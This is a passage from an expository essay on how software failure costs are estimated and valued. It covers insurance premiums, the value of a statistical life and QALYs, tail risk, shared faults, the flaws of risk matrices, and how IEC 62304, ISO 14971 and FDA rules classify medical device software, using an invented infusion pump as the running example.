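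A fair premium is the loss times the probability that the insurer will have to pay, not the loss times the bound. To calculate that probability, the insurer needs a starting belief about p, which the tests then revise. If every value of p from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of failure on the next run after ten clean tests is one in twelve, and the premium is about $83,000. A different starting belief would give a different premium.

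Adding up the premiums for many runs makes the problem clearer. Voas and colleagues let the bound shrink as clean runs accumulate and assume that the program stops for good at its first failure. The insurer then pays at most once, so premiums based on the real probability of paying out could never total more than the insured sum. Voas and colleagues notice that the total soon exceeds that sum for a program with only ten tests, and they blame the lack of testing, but more testing only postpones this. At 95 per cent confidence, the total passes the insured sum once the program has run about 40 per cent as many times in use as it did in testing. Once it has run as often in use as in testing, the customer has paid about twice the insured sum.

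The hospital can make the same error with program B. After three million clean tests, it can state with 95 per cent confidence that B's overdoses cost at most $5 per prescription. If it treats this upper limit as the expected failure cost and compares it with one cent for program A, it will reject B. A fault-free program that passed the same tests would also get a figure of $5. With no change to the program, the figure would be $7.70 at 99 per cent confidence, or one cent at 95 per cent confidence after 1.5 billion clean tests.

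## How far the cost of a failure can be measured

The example assumed that each of program B's overdoses cost $5 million. A real hospital would have to find such a figure, and in one respect costs are harder to measure than probabilities. A tester can run a program a billion times to see how often it fails, but nobody would deliberately overdose patients to measure the cost.

### Missing data

Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, reviewed 68 papers in search of typical values for an economic model of software quality. In the model, a fault that slips through testing adds an expected cost of

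chance that it causes a failure in use × (cost of repairing it + cost of the failure's effects)

Repairing a fault in software already in use took between 3.9 and 250 staff-hours, with a median of 27.6. Companies record repair costs, but the costs of a failure's effects, which include compensation and customer support, were probably the hardest to obtain. These costs depend on the industry, and companies often don't disclose them, to protect their reputation. When software, hardware and machinery fail together, it is often impossible to say how much of the loss one fault caused.

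Wagner's best available substitute was the severity of defects. He cites two sets of typical shares, both from Capers Jones:

| Severity | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not run | 10% | 3% |
| Major functions disabled or wrong | 40% | 15% |
| Minor functions disabled or wrong | 30% | 60% |
| Superficial error | 20% | 22% |

If defects at the four severity levels cost $100,000, $10,000, $1,000 and $100, an average defect costs $14,320 by the first set and $5,122 by the second. These four amounts are invented, because Wagner found no data for turning severity levels into costs.

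Weyuker objected that the usual definitions of risk require information people lack, and that most also ignore information people have, such as how thoroughly they tested the software and what the tests showed. She proposed a definition for industrial use and explored ways to include this evidence in it. Including it should improve estimates of how likely a failure is, but test results don't measure what the failure would cost.

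Even a crude severity scale is much better than counting defects, though. Wagner reports that three bug-finding tools for Java found 81 per cent of the known defects in several projects, but only 22 per cent of the most severe ones. A manager who sorted the defects into just four levels of severity would see that the tools had missed most of the worst ones, which nobody could tell from the total.

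### The same fault in different places

Suppose a program calculates a dose ten times too high, which does $100,000 of harm if it reaches the patient. On one ward, a pharmacist checks every dose and catches 95 per cent of such errors, and each error caught costs $20. The average cost of a failure is 0.95 × $20 + 0.05 × $100,000, or about $5,000. On another ward without a pharmacist, the nurses catch half of the errors, so the same failure costs about $50,000 on average.

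In *failure mode and effects analysis*, engineers often rank each possible failure for severity, likelihood and how easily someone would detect it, then multiply the ranks. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, asks whether a hazard is any less severe just because we can detect it. Detection doesn't make the hazard less severe, but it makes harm less likely if whoever detects it can still act. A pharmacist who spots an overdose before the infusion prevents the harm, while a blood test the next morning detects the overdose just as surely but may prevent very little. The useful quantity is therefore the chance that somebody notices in time, which a rank for detectability can hide.

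Delay also affects financial losses. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (Eslamimehr, 2026) models what a company loses when it suddenly has to stop using a software component, for example because of a court order in a patent dispute. In one calculation, 2,000 transactions arrive each hour, four-fifths of them wait during an outage, and the system can handle 3,000 an hour once it recovers. A one-hour outage causes 2,080 transaction-hours of waiting, a two-hour outage 8,320, and a four-hour outage 33,280. Doubling the length of the outage quadruples the total waiting time because twice as many transactions wait, each for twice as long on average.

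The average cost of an outage therefore differs from the cost of a typical one. In the model, a bank also owes customers compensation after four hours and may face a fine after twelve. When the component is withdrawn, an outage of median length costs the bank $15.3 million, but the average over all possible lengths is $36.8 million.

Expected failure cost is still meaningful. The costs, like the operational profile, are specific to one setting and need a new estimate for each new one. A supplier could state how often each kind of failure occurs under a given pattern of use, and each hospital could then add its own costs.

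### Death and injury on the same scale as money

The hospital needs a common unit to compare an overdose with a pharmacist's time. Many governments use the *value of a statistical life* to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The American product-safety regulator, in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), bases this value on what a person would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 patients would each pay $142 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. None of them has agreed to die for that amount, and the figure doesn't apply to a known person facing certain death.

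The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year. According to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, the value was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and incomes. At $14.2 million per death, a software fault that kills one patient per ten million prescriptions adds $1.42 to the expected cost of each prescription.

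Most injuries are not fatal, and health economists measure them in *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. NICE, the body that assesses whether medicines are worth their cost to the health service in England, explains that QALYs combine the length of life with its quality. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poorer health as a fraction. NICE prefers to describe patients' health with a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The fractions come from asking members of the public how good or bad different states of health would be. If an overdose leaves a patient to live 20 years at 0.7 instead of 0.9, the patient loses 4 QALYs.

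NICE's threshold is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained, so those 4 QALYs come to £100,000 to £140,000. For treatments of ultra-rare diseases, the threshold is £100,000 to £300,000. The standard range was £20,000 to £30,000 until April 2026, and The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* links the rise to trade negotiations. The threshold therefore shows what a government will spend on health, which isn't the same as what health is worth to the patient.

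The two methods can give very different figures. If an overdose kills a 40-year-old with 40 healthy years ahead, the loss is £1 million to £1.4 million at the British threshold, a small fraction of the American figure. If it kills an 85-year-old who would have lived four more years at a quality weight of 0.6, the loss is 2.4 QALYs, or at most £84,000. The American figure is the same for both deaths. A hospital that used QALYs alone would therefore assign a low cost to faults on its geriatric ward.

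Attempts to adjust the American figure for age have also gone badly. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a lower value for people over 65 in a 2003 analysis, and after the outcry other agencies avoided doing the same. In 2024 the product-safety regulator adopted guidance that doubled the value for children to $26 million, as a test of how much its results depended on the choice. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. The regulator found that the evidence came from only four surveys, that the value used for a person would halve on their eighteenth birthday, and that the higher figure could look like a way to inflate the benefits of new rules.

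But an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two often leads to the same decision. Among the four invented faults in the hospital's program, the one that gave newborns adult doses accounted for 98 per cent of the expected cost. If the hospital halved its estimate of that fault's cost, the fault would still account for 97 per cent of the total, and programmers should still fix it first.

Some people object to putting any price on life. Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, points out that the American Clean Air Act directs the EPA to set pollution rules without weighing industry's costs against the money value of better health, and suggests that Congress understood society's aversion to pricing life. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the lives that its rules on fine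 particles and ozone would save, because it considered past estimates too uncertain. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the American system for valuing health risks over forty years ago, called a value of zero "unprecedented", according to Newsday. He seems right that this is worse than an uncertain estimate, because a sum that includes industry's costs but leaves out deaths treats each death as costing nothing.

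A hospital could avoid this by first setting a limit on fatal failures, then comparing costs only among the programs that meet it. This is reasonable, but the limit still implies a price for preventing a death. Suppose one program kills one patient in ten million prescriptions, and another kills one in twenty million but costs $1 more per prescription. The second program saves one life for every $20 million spent. A hospital that sets its limit at one in ten million and buys the cheaper program has decided that preventing a death is not worth $20 million.

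### Equal averages and rare disasters

Suppose one billing program makes small errors that cost a hospital $1 million every year. Another makes no errors in most years, but each year it has a 1-in-200 chance of destroying the accounts, which would cost $200 million. Both have an expected failure cost of $1 million a year. A hospital with $20 million in reserve could absorb the first program's losses indefinitely, but a failure of the second could force it to close.

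A *tail measure* shows the difference. One such measure is the average of the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, which economists call *conditional value-at-risk* or *expected shortfall*:

| | Many small losses | One rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Loss that 99% of years do not exceed | $1 million | $0 |
| Average of the worst 1% of years | $1 million | $100 million |

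For the second program, half of the worst 1 per cent of years bring a loss of $200 million and the other half bring none, so the average loss in those years is $100 million. The simpler measure in the middle row, the loss that 99 per cent of years do not exceed, can mislead. A manager who looked only at that measure would prefer the program that can close the hospital.

Eslamimehr's study gives a more realistic comparison of a bank, a mobile phone operator and an airline, each forced to withdraw a component. The companies are anonymous and the data are synthetic, set to match public benchmarks. Eslamimehr simulated 200,000 outcomes for each possible response to the withdrawal. With the best response, the bank lost $463.8 million on average, 4 per cent more than the phone operator's $446.8 million. But in the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, the bank lost $1,536.6 million on average, 72 per cent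 more than the operator's $892.9 million. The bank's worst outcomes came mainly from customers leaving with their deposits.

About three-quarters of the variation in the bank's losses came from uncertainty about the inputs, such as how readily customers leave, and the rest came from chance events. Better information about customers could therefore make the tail look much smaller or larger without any change to the software. Tail measures in general have this weakness because they depend on the outcomes with the fewest data. With 50 years of real records, for example, the worst 1 per cent is half a year. The tail measure also gives little information about everyday losses, so the hospital needs the average as well.

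### One fault in every copy

Insurance can remove much of the financial danger of a rare disaster. If 200 hospitals face the $200 million loss independently, about one of them suffers it each year, and each can pay a premium a little above $1 million. But if all 200 run the same program and the same date triggers the fault, they all suffer the loss on the same day, and the claims bankrupt the insurer.

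If 1,000 hospitals each have a one in 1,000 chance per year of losing all their infusion pumps, an average of one hospital a year is hit. When the cause is a local power fault, the chance of ten or more being hit in the same year is about one in nine million. A fault in software they all use would instead hit all 1,000 together, once in 1,000 years on average. A single hospital without pumps can borrow some from its neighbours, but when every hospital needs them, nobody has any to lend. If this raises the cost from $1 million to $5 million per hospital, the total expected cost rises from $1 million to $5 million a year.

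Spare hardware doesn't help with faults in software that all the servers run. In Eslamimehr's model of the bank, a cluster has six servers and needs four of them to keep working. It loses too many servers about once in 800 years, but a fault in their shared software stops the system about once a year.

On the other hand, a shared fault needs to be found only once. Suppose 10,000 pumps have a fault that makes each of them fail once in 10,000 years of use. The first failure comes after about a year. If the manufacturer then repairs every pump within a month, there will be about 1.1 failures in ten years, on average. If each pump had a different, equally rare fault, each repair would help only one pump, and there would be about ten failures.

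This advantage depends on failures happening one at a time, and on someone reporting the first failure and recognising the software as the cause. If a date or an attacker triggers the fault everywhere at once, no early failure gives a warning. A repair can also introduce a new fault into all 10,000 pumps, which is a good reason to install it on a few of them first.

### Multiplying ranks

Organisations that lack figures often use a *risk matrix*, a grid with categories of likelihood on one side and categories of harm on the other. The UK Civil Aviation Authority publishes one in which likelihood runs from "rare" (1) to "almost certain" (5) and impact from "very low" (1) to "very high" (5). Multiplying the two ranks gives the score, so a rare failure with very high impact scores 5, the same as an almost certain failure with very low impact.

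Ranks only put things in order, so their products have no clear meaning, and multiplying them pushes rare catastrophes down the list. Suppose each step on the likelihood and impact scales stands for a tenfold increase. A rare failure with very high impact is then ten times as bad, in expected cost, as an unlikely failure with medium impact. But the first scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the second scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the second is listed as worse.

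In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a risk matrix can rank risks worse than guesswork would. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu explain his demonstration in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015). The matrix divides likelihood and severity into low and high. A risk is rated low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Cox assumed that more severe events are less frequent, so that frequency = z − severity for some constant z.

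To apply this to a hospital, let "high" mean a chance above 50 per cent in a year, or a cost above $50,000. With z at 0.75 and $100,000 as one unit of severity, these three faults all fit Cox's equation:

| Fault | Chance in a year | Cost | Matrix rating | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints duplicate labels | 40% | $35,000 | Low | $14,000 |
| Loses a day of records | 15% | $60,000 | Medium | $9,000 |
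| Sends late reminders | 70% | $5,000 | Medium | $3,500 |

The fault with the lowest rating has the highest expected cost. With this value of z, whenever the matrix rates one fault low and another medium, the one rated low has the higher expected cost. The matrix therefore ranks all of these pairs wrongly, whereas ranking them at random would get half right on average.

Krisper retells another of Cox's cases, which applies an American military standard to two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top rating for frequency, but the ten-pound spill counts as more severe. The ten-pound leak therefore comes out as a high risk and the other as a medium one, even though the one-ounce spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

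The trouble is that risks with the same expected cost lie on a curve, since likelihood has to fall as harm rises, and this curve cuts across the matrix's straight-sided cells. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that if every risk in a red (highest-risk) cell must be larger than every risk in a green (lowest-risk) cell, no red cell can share an edge with a green one, so the matrix needs at least three colours. Cox also requires that a small increase in both likelihood and harm not turn green straight into red, and that cells containing equally large risks have the same colour as far as possible. If the scales start at zero, the whole bottom row then has to be green. This is awkward for software whose worst failures are very rare, because that row holds the least likely failures, including any that would kill.

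It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on twelve infections that patients could catch from donated blood in Canada. The more severe infections tended to be rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. Even so, whenever the matrix put two of these infections in different categories, it ranked them correctly, although risks in its lowest category differed by a factor of 1,000. The matrix gave a wrong order only when the researchers added cases generated from a curve fitted to the data. They conclude that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them.

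The categories in their matrix grew roughly tenfold at each step, which probably helped. *Adding* the ranks is crude, but if every step is exactly tenfold, it can put two risks in the wrong order only when their totals differ by 1, and the risk ranked lower is then at most ten times as large as the other. Krisper would rather abandon matrices and have people estimate ranges, such as "between $20,000 and $200,000", and calculate with those. This seems to take little extra work, because anyone who can place a failure in a well-defined category has already estimated a range.

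Some rankings would lead to poor choices even with better cost estimates. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues that working down a list of priorities can waste money when the benefits of different measures are correlated. Suppose either of two repairs would prevent the same overdoses and save $2 per prescription, while a third would prevent different ones and save $1.50. A hospital that can afford two repairs would save $2 per prescription by choosing the top two, but $3.50 by choosing one of them and the third.

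### When the loss falls on someone else

Suppose errors in calculating doses by hand kill one adult patient a year at a large hospital, and a new program would prevent these deaths. The program has a fault that would kill one newborn every five years. Newborns gain nothing from the program, because a specialist pharmacist already calculates their doses safely. Total deaths would fall from 1 to 0.2 a year, so the program looks like a clear improvement.

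The parents of a newborn could fairly object that, unlike a person who accepts a risk for their own benefit, their child would bear a risk for the sake of strangers, and that nobody asked the child or the parents. A total doesn't show this, because it adds up gains and losses as if they all belonged to one person. The matrix of stakeholders used to calculate the mean failure cost would show who loses, but not whether imposing that loss is fair.

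The usual reply is that every decision to accept or reject a program trades one group's risk against another's. The adults did not consent to errors in hand calculation either, and keeping the old method would lead to five times as many deaths among them. No option has everybody's consent, so a lack of consent alone can't rule one out.

This reply is a good argument against a veto, but it doesn't show that the option with the lowest total should always be chosen. The hospital could use the program for adults and keep the pharmacist for newborns, which would prevent both kinds of death. If each death is valued at $14.2 million, the total alone would justify spending up to $2.84 million a year on this arrangement. The two views lead to different choices only if separate care for newborns costs more than that.

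Official guidance increasingly leaves room for such judgements outside the total. Under the British Treasury's 2026 guidance on public spending, no single headline figure determines value for money, and effects on different groups are among the things to consider, according to a summary on the London Datastore. NICE can accept a higher price where a disease involves significant health inequalities. The American product-safety regulator, while withdrawing its double value for children, noted that it could still openly give children priority as a matter of policy. Making the judgement openly seems better than raising the value placed on a child's life until the calculation gives the desired answer, because other people can see the judgement and dispute it.

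### When a rough estimate is enough

Program A, which sometimes refuses a prescription, was a better buy than program B as long as an overdose cost more than $10,000. At $14.2 million per death, the average overdose costs that much if one in 1,420 is fatal, even if the others do no harm. One can use a rough estimate by working out the cost at which the decision would change, then asking whether the real cost could plausibly be on the other side.

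Rough estimates of the loss from each option can lead to the wrong choice. Eslamimehr compared the full simulation with the usual shortcut, which uses one typical value for each input. For the bank, the shortcut underestimated the loss from the best response, licensing a substitute, by 23 per cent. It still picked that response because it underestimated the other options too and the substitute was well ahead. For the airline, the shortcut was only 8 per cent too low for the best response, a rushed redesign, but it picked simply waiting, which was the worst of the four options. It put the loss at $302.8 million for waiting and $317.9 million for the redesign, while the full simulation gave $385.0 million and $345.3 million. The shortcut had ignored the chance that the redesign would be ready early enough to be worthwhile.

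A rough estimate also can't settle a decision when the cost at which the decision would change is well inside the plausible range. Suppose that cost is $2 million per overdose, and doctors can say only that between one overdose in 100 and one in two would be fatal. If a life is valued at $14.2 million, an overdose costs between $142,000 and $7.1 million, counting deaths alone. Reviewing a few hundred past overdoses would help settle the decision much more than arguing over whether a life is worth $14.2 million or $13.7 million.

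## How medical device rules treat software failure

Before a manufacturer can sell an infusion pump, it has to show regulators that it has dealt with the ways the pump could hurt people. Regulators around the world recognise ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, as the way to do this. It defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is, which is close to an expected failure cost. A companion standard, IEC 62304, covers how manufacturers develop and maintain the software. When they work out how much care a piece of software needs, they have to assume that it will fail rather than estimate how likely failure is.

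### From hazard to harm

Suppose a pump should give a patient 2 millilitres an hour of a strong painkiller. (The pump and its figures are invented.) Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer traces a chain from the source of the danger to the injury:

1. The *hazard* is a potential source of harm. Here it is the painkiller, which can stop a patient's breathing.
2. The *sequence of events* leads from the hazard to the patient. The nurse enters 2, a software fault drives the motor ten times too fast, and nobody notices.
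3. The *hazardous situation* is the circumstance in which someone is exposed to the hazard. The drug is now flowing into the patient at 20 millilitres an hour.
4. The *harm* is the injury itself. The patient stops breathing and dies.

In this scheme, software can contribute to a sequence of events that leads to harm, but it is not itself a hazard because code can't hurt anyone directly. IEC's *Medical device software* (2009), a technical report that explains how to apply ISO 14971 to software, divides these contributions into errors in the specification and errors in the code. A program that meets its specification can therefore still contribute to harm. Misleading information also counts as a contribution, so the scheme covers a dose program that only displays a number.

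The manufacturer has to consider every sequence of events it can reasonably foresee, and there are usually many. In *A preliminary hazard analysis for the GIP number entry software*, Masci identifies common design errors in the part of a pump's software that accepts numbers from the nurse. Many of the same problems apply to ventilators and radiotherapy machines.

Next comes the estimate of risk. Medical Device HQ's *Medical device software risk management and IEC 62304 terminology* explains how manufacturers split the probability of harm, P₀, into two parts:

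P₀ = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P₂ is the probability that it leads to harm. Suppose the pump's software runs the motor too fast on one infusion in 100,000, and nurses miss half of these errors. P₁ is then one in 200,000. If one in 20 of the patients who get the overdose dies, P₂ is 0.05, and the pump kills one patient in 4 million infusions. The split lets engineers work on P₁ while doctors estimate P₂.

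The manufacturer then compares the probability and severity with its own criteria, usually in a risk matrix. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer adds *risk controls*, such as an alarm or a mechanical limit, and estimates the risk again. It also has to keep collecting information after the pump goes on sale.

### Software that always fails

The first edition of IEC 62304, published in 2006, did not let manufacturers use a figure such as one in 100,000 for the probability of software failure. If software that departed from its specification could cause a hazard, "the probability of such a malfunction shall be assumed to be 100%". The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, quotes this sentence and has criticised it at length.

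The next table shows how much the assumption matters for the pump. The last column is for a pump with an added mechanical valve that shuts the line if the flow exceeds 4 millilitres an hour. Suppose the valve fails to shut one time in 100,000, independently of the software.

| How often the software runs the motor too fast | Deaths without the valve | Deaths with the valve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 infusion in 100,000 | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 400 billion |
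| 1 in 100 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 400 million |
| Every infusion | 1 in 40 | 1 in 4 million |

With the valve, a pump whose software always fails is as safe as one without it whose software fails once in 100,000 infusions. Testing a valve is much easier than establishing such a low failure rate for software.

The bottom row is absurd as an estimate of real risk, though. A hospital that gives 20,000 infusions a year would expect 500 deaths without the valve. The Johner Institute describes a program that recommends medication and is assumed to show the wrong one almost always. Somebody may notice, and the patient may tolerate the drug, but the probability of harm is still between 1 per cent and nearly 100 per cent. By that estimate, hardly any program that recommends medication could be sold.

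According to Georg Heidenreich, who followed the discussions in the standards group, this was a misreading. The assumption that a software failure has a probability of 1 was meant only for sorting software into safety classes, not for deciding whether a risk was acceptable. The 2015 amendment keeps the assumption but explicitly limits it to safety classification, and manufacturers may use more realistic figures elsewhere.

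The IEC's technical report advises manufacturers to look for software faults that could lead to hazardous situations instead of estimating probabilities. It says the risks from these faults most often have to be judged on severity alone. The report is guidance, and IEC does not intend inspectors to base their assessments on it. Still, manufacturers can find the advice hard to apply. A forum user called Agent J had a chart that combined severity and probability, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and wanted to know which probability to use when only severity counts. Using the highest makes almost every serious failure look unacceptable, while using the lowest means a fatal one might be judged acceptable.

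Medical Device HQ's account suggests that the manufacturer starts from the highest probability only for P₁, not for P₂, and only before adding any risk controls. The valve can then lower P₁, and P₂ still reflects that most patients survive the overdose.

### The safety class of an infusion pump

IEC 62304 has three safety classes. As the Johner Institute explains, a manufacturer chooses one by asking what could happen if the software failed, after allowing for any risk controls outside the software:

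| Class | What a software failure could lead to | What the manufacturer has to document |
|---|---|---|
| A | No hazardous situation, or only an acceptable risk | Requirements, system tests and release |
| B | An unacceptable risk of injury, but not of serious injury | Also the software's architecture and the testing of its parts |
| C | An unacceptable risk of serious injury or death | Also the detailed design |

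Software that nobody has classified counts as class C.

The painkiller pump's software is clearly class C without the valve, since the software is assumed to fail and the overdose can kill. Adding the valve lowers the death rate to one in 4 million infusions, even if the software is still assumed to fail. If that risk is acceptable under the manufacturer's criteria, the class depends on what happens when the valve works. The software is class B if a flow of up to 4 millilitres an hour could make a patient ill but not seriously so, and class A if that flow is harmless.

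The valve has to cover every way the software could hurt someone. A flow that is harmless for an adult may kill a newborn, so the lower class holds only if the pump is for adults. If the pump also delivers a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, a fault that stops the motor could be fatal, and a valve that limits the flow can't prevent that. The software is then class C again, unless something independent of it, such as a separate alarm, brings a nurse in time. A pump for many different drugs also needs a wide range of flow rates, so a limit low enough to be safe for all of them would be too low for the pump to be useful.

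The control has to be outside the software but can be inside the pump. A second program on its own processor can lower the class if it checks the first and steps in when something is wrong. A nurse who checks each value before the pump acts on it can also lower the class, though the manufacturer will usually have to show in usability tests that nurses catch the errors. Software that monitors another part of the same system may well make the pump safer, but it doesn't lower the class. One reason for this caution is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that relied on software for protection that earlier models had provided in hardware.

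None of the classes sets a permitted failure rate. Like the levels of DO-178C in aviation, they base the amount of work developers must do on the severity of a possible failure, but don't specify how much safer that work makes the software. The Johner Institute sees little point in arguing over whether software belongs in class B or C, because professional developers would write a detailed design and test each part anyway. It recommends developing all medical software to the requirements of class C.

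### Why assume the worst?

The IEC's report justifies setting probability aside on the grounds that it is very difficult to estimate and that software does not wear out and fail at random. Software doesn't wear out, but that doesn't justify setting probability aside because, as Rushby argues, the circumstances that trigger a fault still arise at random. The difficulty of estimating the probability is a better reason. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the pump runs too fast on no more than one infusion in 100,000, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 representative infusions without such an error, and would have to repeat them after every software change.

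Another reason to base the safety class on severity rather than failure rate is that manufacturers choose the class early, before they have a finished program to test. The class then determines how thoroughly they design and check the program. A manufacturer that assumed a low failure rate to justify a lower class could skip some of the work needed to achieve that rate. It would also have an incentive to choose a low estimate. Severity is much easier to judge at that stage, because anyone who knows what the drug does can say what an overdose would do.

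The drawback is that better software does not lower the classification. Suppose the manufacturer proves that its program can never ask the motor for more than 4 millilitres an hour. This might protect patients as well as the valve does, but the software would still be class C, because the manufacturer has to assume that it fails. The rule therefore gives manufacturers more reason to build a valve than to produce a proof. That made good sense when such proofs were rare and expensive, but it makes less sense now. A valve does still have the advantage of working even when the specification is wrong.

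### One failure in 100 uses

The Johner Institute thinks manufacturers can estimate the probability of software failure well enough for risk management. It points out that user errors are also hard to predict, but nobody demands that manufacturers assume every user will make them. A rough estimate is enough, because each probability category in a typical risk matrix spans about two orders of magnitude. The institute also argues that a single successful test refutes the claim that software fails 100 per cent of the time. This last argument doesn't undermine the assumption, which is a deliberate worst case that nobody takes to be the actual failure rate.

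The institute says that if a manufacturer follows good development practice and its tests run close to 100 per cent of the relevant code, it should be able to assume no more than one failure in 100 uses, even for new software. For software with a good record in service, the institute says the figure should be at least ten times lower.

This number does not follow from the published data that the institute cites. Those data include 1.4 critical defects per thousand lines in a safety-critical system and about 30 defects per thousand lines in Windows XP. The Windows figure amounts to more than a million defects, yet the system ran for an average of 300 hours between failures. Like Adams's data from IBM, the Windows figures mostly show that a count of faults reveals little about failures. The institute also cites research on Java projects, from which it infers that tests covering 80 per cent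 of a program's statements find about 70 per cent of its defects. This does not show how often the other 30 per cent would cause trouble. One in 100 is therefore a judgement based on experience, and it must be assessed on other evidence.

Full code coverage does not guarantee a low failure rate. The original dose program, with 100 typed in place of 80, has two branches. A tester who tries patients of 70 and 120 kilograms runs every line, for 100 per cent coverage, and gets the right dose both times. On the adult ward, the program still gives one patient in five too much, which is 20 times the institute's figure. Good practice would probably include a test at the 800-milligram ceiling, which would likely expose this fault. But the developers of the first Space Shuttle software aimed for very high reliability, and one of its faults still spoiled more than one start-up in 100.

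Knight and Leveson's experiment is more encouraging, since even the worst of their programs failed on less than 1 per cent of inputs. But the programs had to pass acceptance tests first, which would have eliminated most of those that failed much more often. The inputs in the experiment also came from the same kind of source as those in the acceptance tests, and a manufacturer can't assume the same when its pump moves from the laboratory to a ward.

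A failure rate of one in 100 runs seems a fair guess for a small program that has passed realistic tests, but it isn't a safe upper limit for new software in general. Almost any manufacturer that knows how people will use its product can test for this rate instead of guessing, since showing it takes about 300 runs without a failure.

The figure would change little for the painkiller pump. At one failure in 100 infusions and without the valve, the pump would kill one patient in 4,000, or five a year at the hospital with 20,000 infusions, so the manufacturer would still need the valve. The figure matters more for mild harms. Suppose a failure only delays an infusion, and one delay in 1,000 causes temporary discomfort. If the manufacturer assumes that the software always fails, one infusion in 1,000 causes discomfort. With the institute's figure, it is one in 100,000, which a manufacturer could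 more easily accept. The figure also matters for programs that run on an ordinary computer, which has no hardware safeguard.

### Two levels in place of three classes

The IEC has been working on a second edition of the standard for years. An earlier draft, IEC's *Health software* (2021), replaced the safety classes with a "software process rigor level", but the project stalled because the main parties could not agree, according to Jama Software's *[Webinar Recap] IEC 62304 Edition 2*. The current draft keeps the rigor level and would extend the standard from medical devices to all health software. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), Level I essentially replaces class A, and Level II replaces classes B and C.

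The draft also changes what manufacturers have to assume. Christian Kaestner, one of its drafters, explained the new wording in a webinar. According to Kaestner and Furlong's *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, the manufacturer must assume a 100 per cent probability that the software contains defects, but may use a lower probability that they cause failures if it can justify one. If it can't quantify that probability, it has to assume the highest level. In terms of the survival equation, the draft sets P(faulty) to 1 and lets the manufacturer argue for a lower q, the probability that a faulty program fails on a demand. Nuclear regulators have traditionally reasoned in the same way. This seems a clear improvement on the present rule, because it assumes only what is almost certainly true of a large program and allows evidence about how likely the defects are to cause failures.

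It is still uncertain how strict the test for Level I will be. According to Kaestner and Furlong, software can qualify if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm, or if the harm would be negligible, and the drafters are working hard on an annex that explains "unlikely" and "negligible". IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) reports a stricter test from the IEC's design specification, under which Level I requires a finding that the software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation. Controls outside the software will still count toward classification. Mannion (2025), in *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, warns that manufacturers with class B software will face many more requirements because that software in effect moves into class C. The Johner Institute reports that some members of the German committee have discussed letting manufacturers bring back something like classes B and C within Level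 II.

The 2015 rules apply until the new edition is published, and reported publication dates conflict. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* announced it for 12 August 2026, and the same firm later wrote that the final-draft phase had begun in May 2026 and that the text was now stable. But the project record for IEC's *Health software*, which the Serbian standards body reproduces, shows the project still at the committee-draft stage, with a committee draft dated 29 May 2026. The text must then go through a draft for voting and a final draft. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the drafters had worked through almost 1,500 comments and were about to issue a second committee draft. It expected a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029, though the IEC's own forecast was October 2028.

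The United States already has a two-level scheme. In 2023, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* replaced three "levels of concern" with *basic* and *enhanced* documentation. A manufacturer must submit enhanced documentation if a software failure or flaw could present a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. It must judge this before taking any risk controls into account, so the valve on the painkiller pump does not lower the documentation level. The Johner Institute notes that the levels determine only what a manufacturer sends to the FDA, not what it must produce for its own files. IntuitionLabs still describes these two levels as the FDA's scheme in an article updated in October 2026.

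The schemes would probably treat different versions of the pump as follows:

| Pump | IEC 62304 (2015) | Draft second edition | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valve | C | II | Enhanced |
| Valve that prevents serious injury | B | II | Enhanced |
| Valve that prevents any injury | A | I | Enhanced |
| The same valve, but stopping the drug could kill | C | II | Enhanced |

### Grading by severity

These rules grade software by the harm its worst plausible failure could cause, regardless of how likely that failure is. The classes therefore don't measure expected harm, which also depends on how often the software fails. Nor does a program's class depend on whether it is correct. A class A program may have faults, and a class C program that met its specification on every input would still be class C.

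Ranking programs by class often gives the same order as ranking them by expected cost. Of the hospital's two dose programs, the one that refuses prescriptions would normally be in a lower class than the one that silently gives overdoses, and the hospital also calculated a much lower expected cost for it. But if the second program gave an overdose only once in a trillion prescriptions, its expected cost would be far below that of the first, while its class would stay the same.

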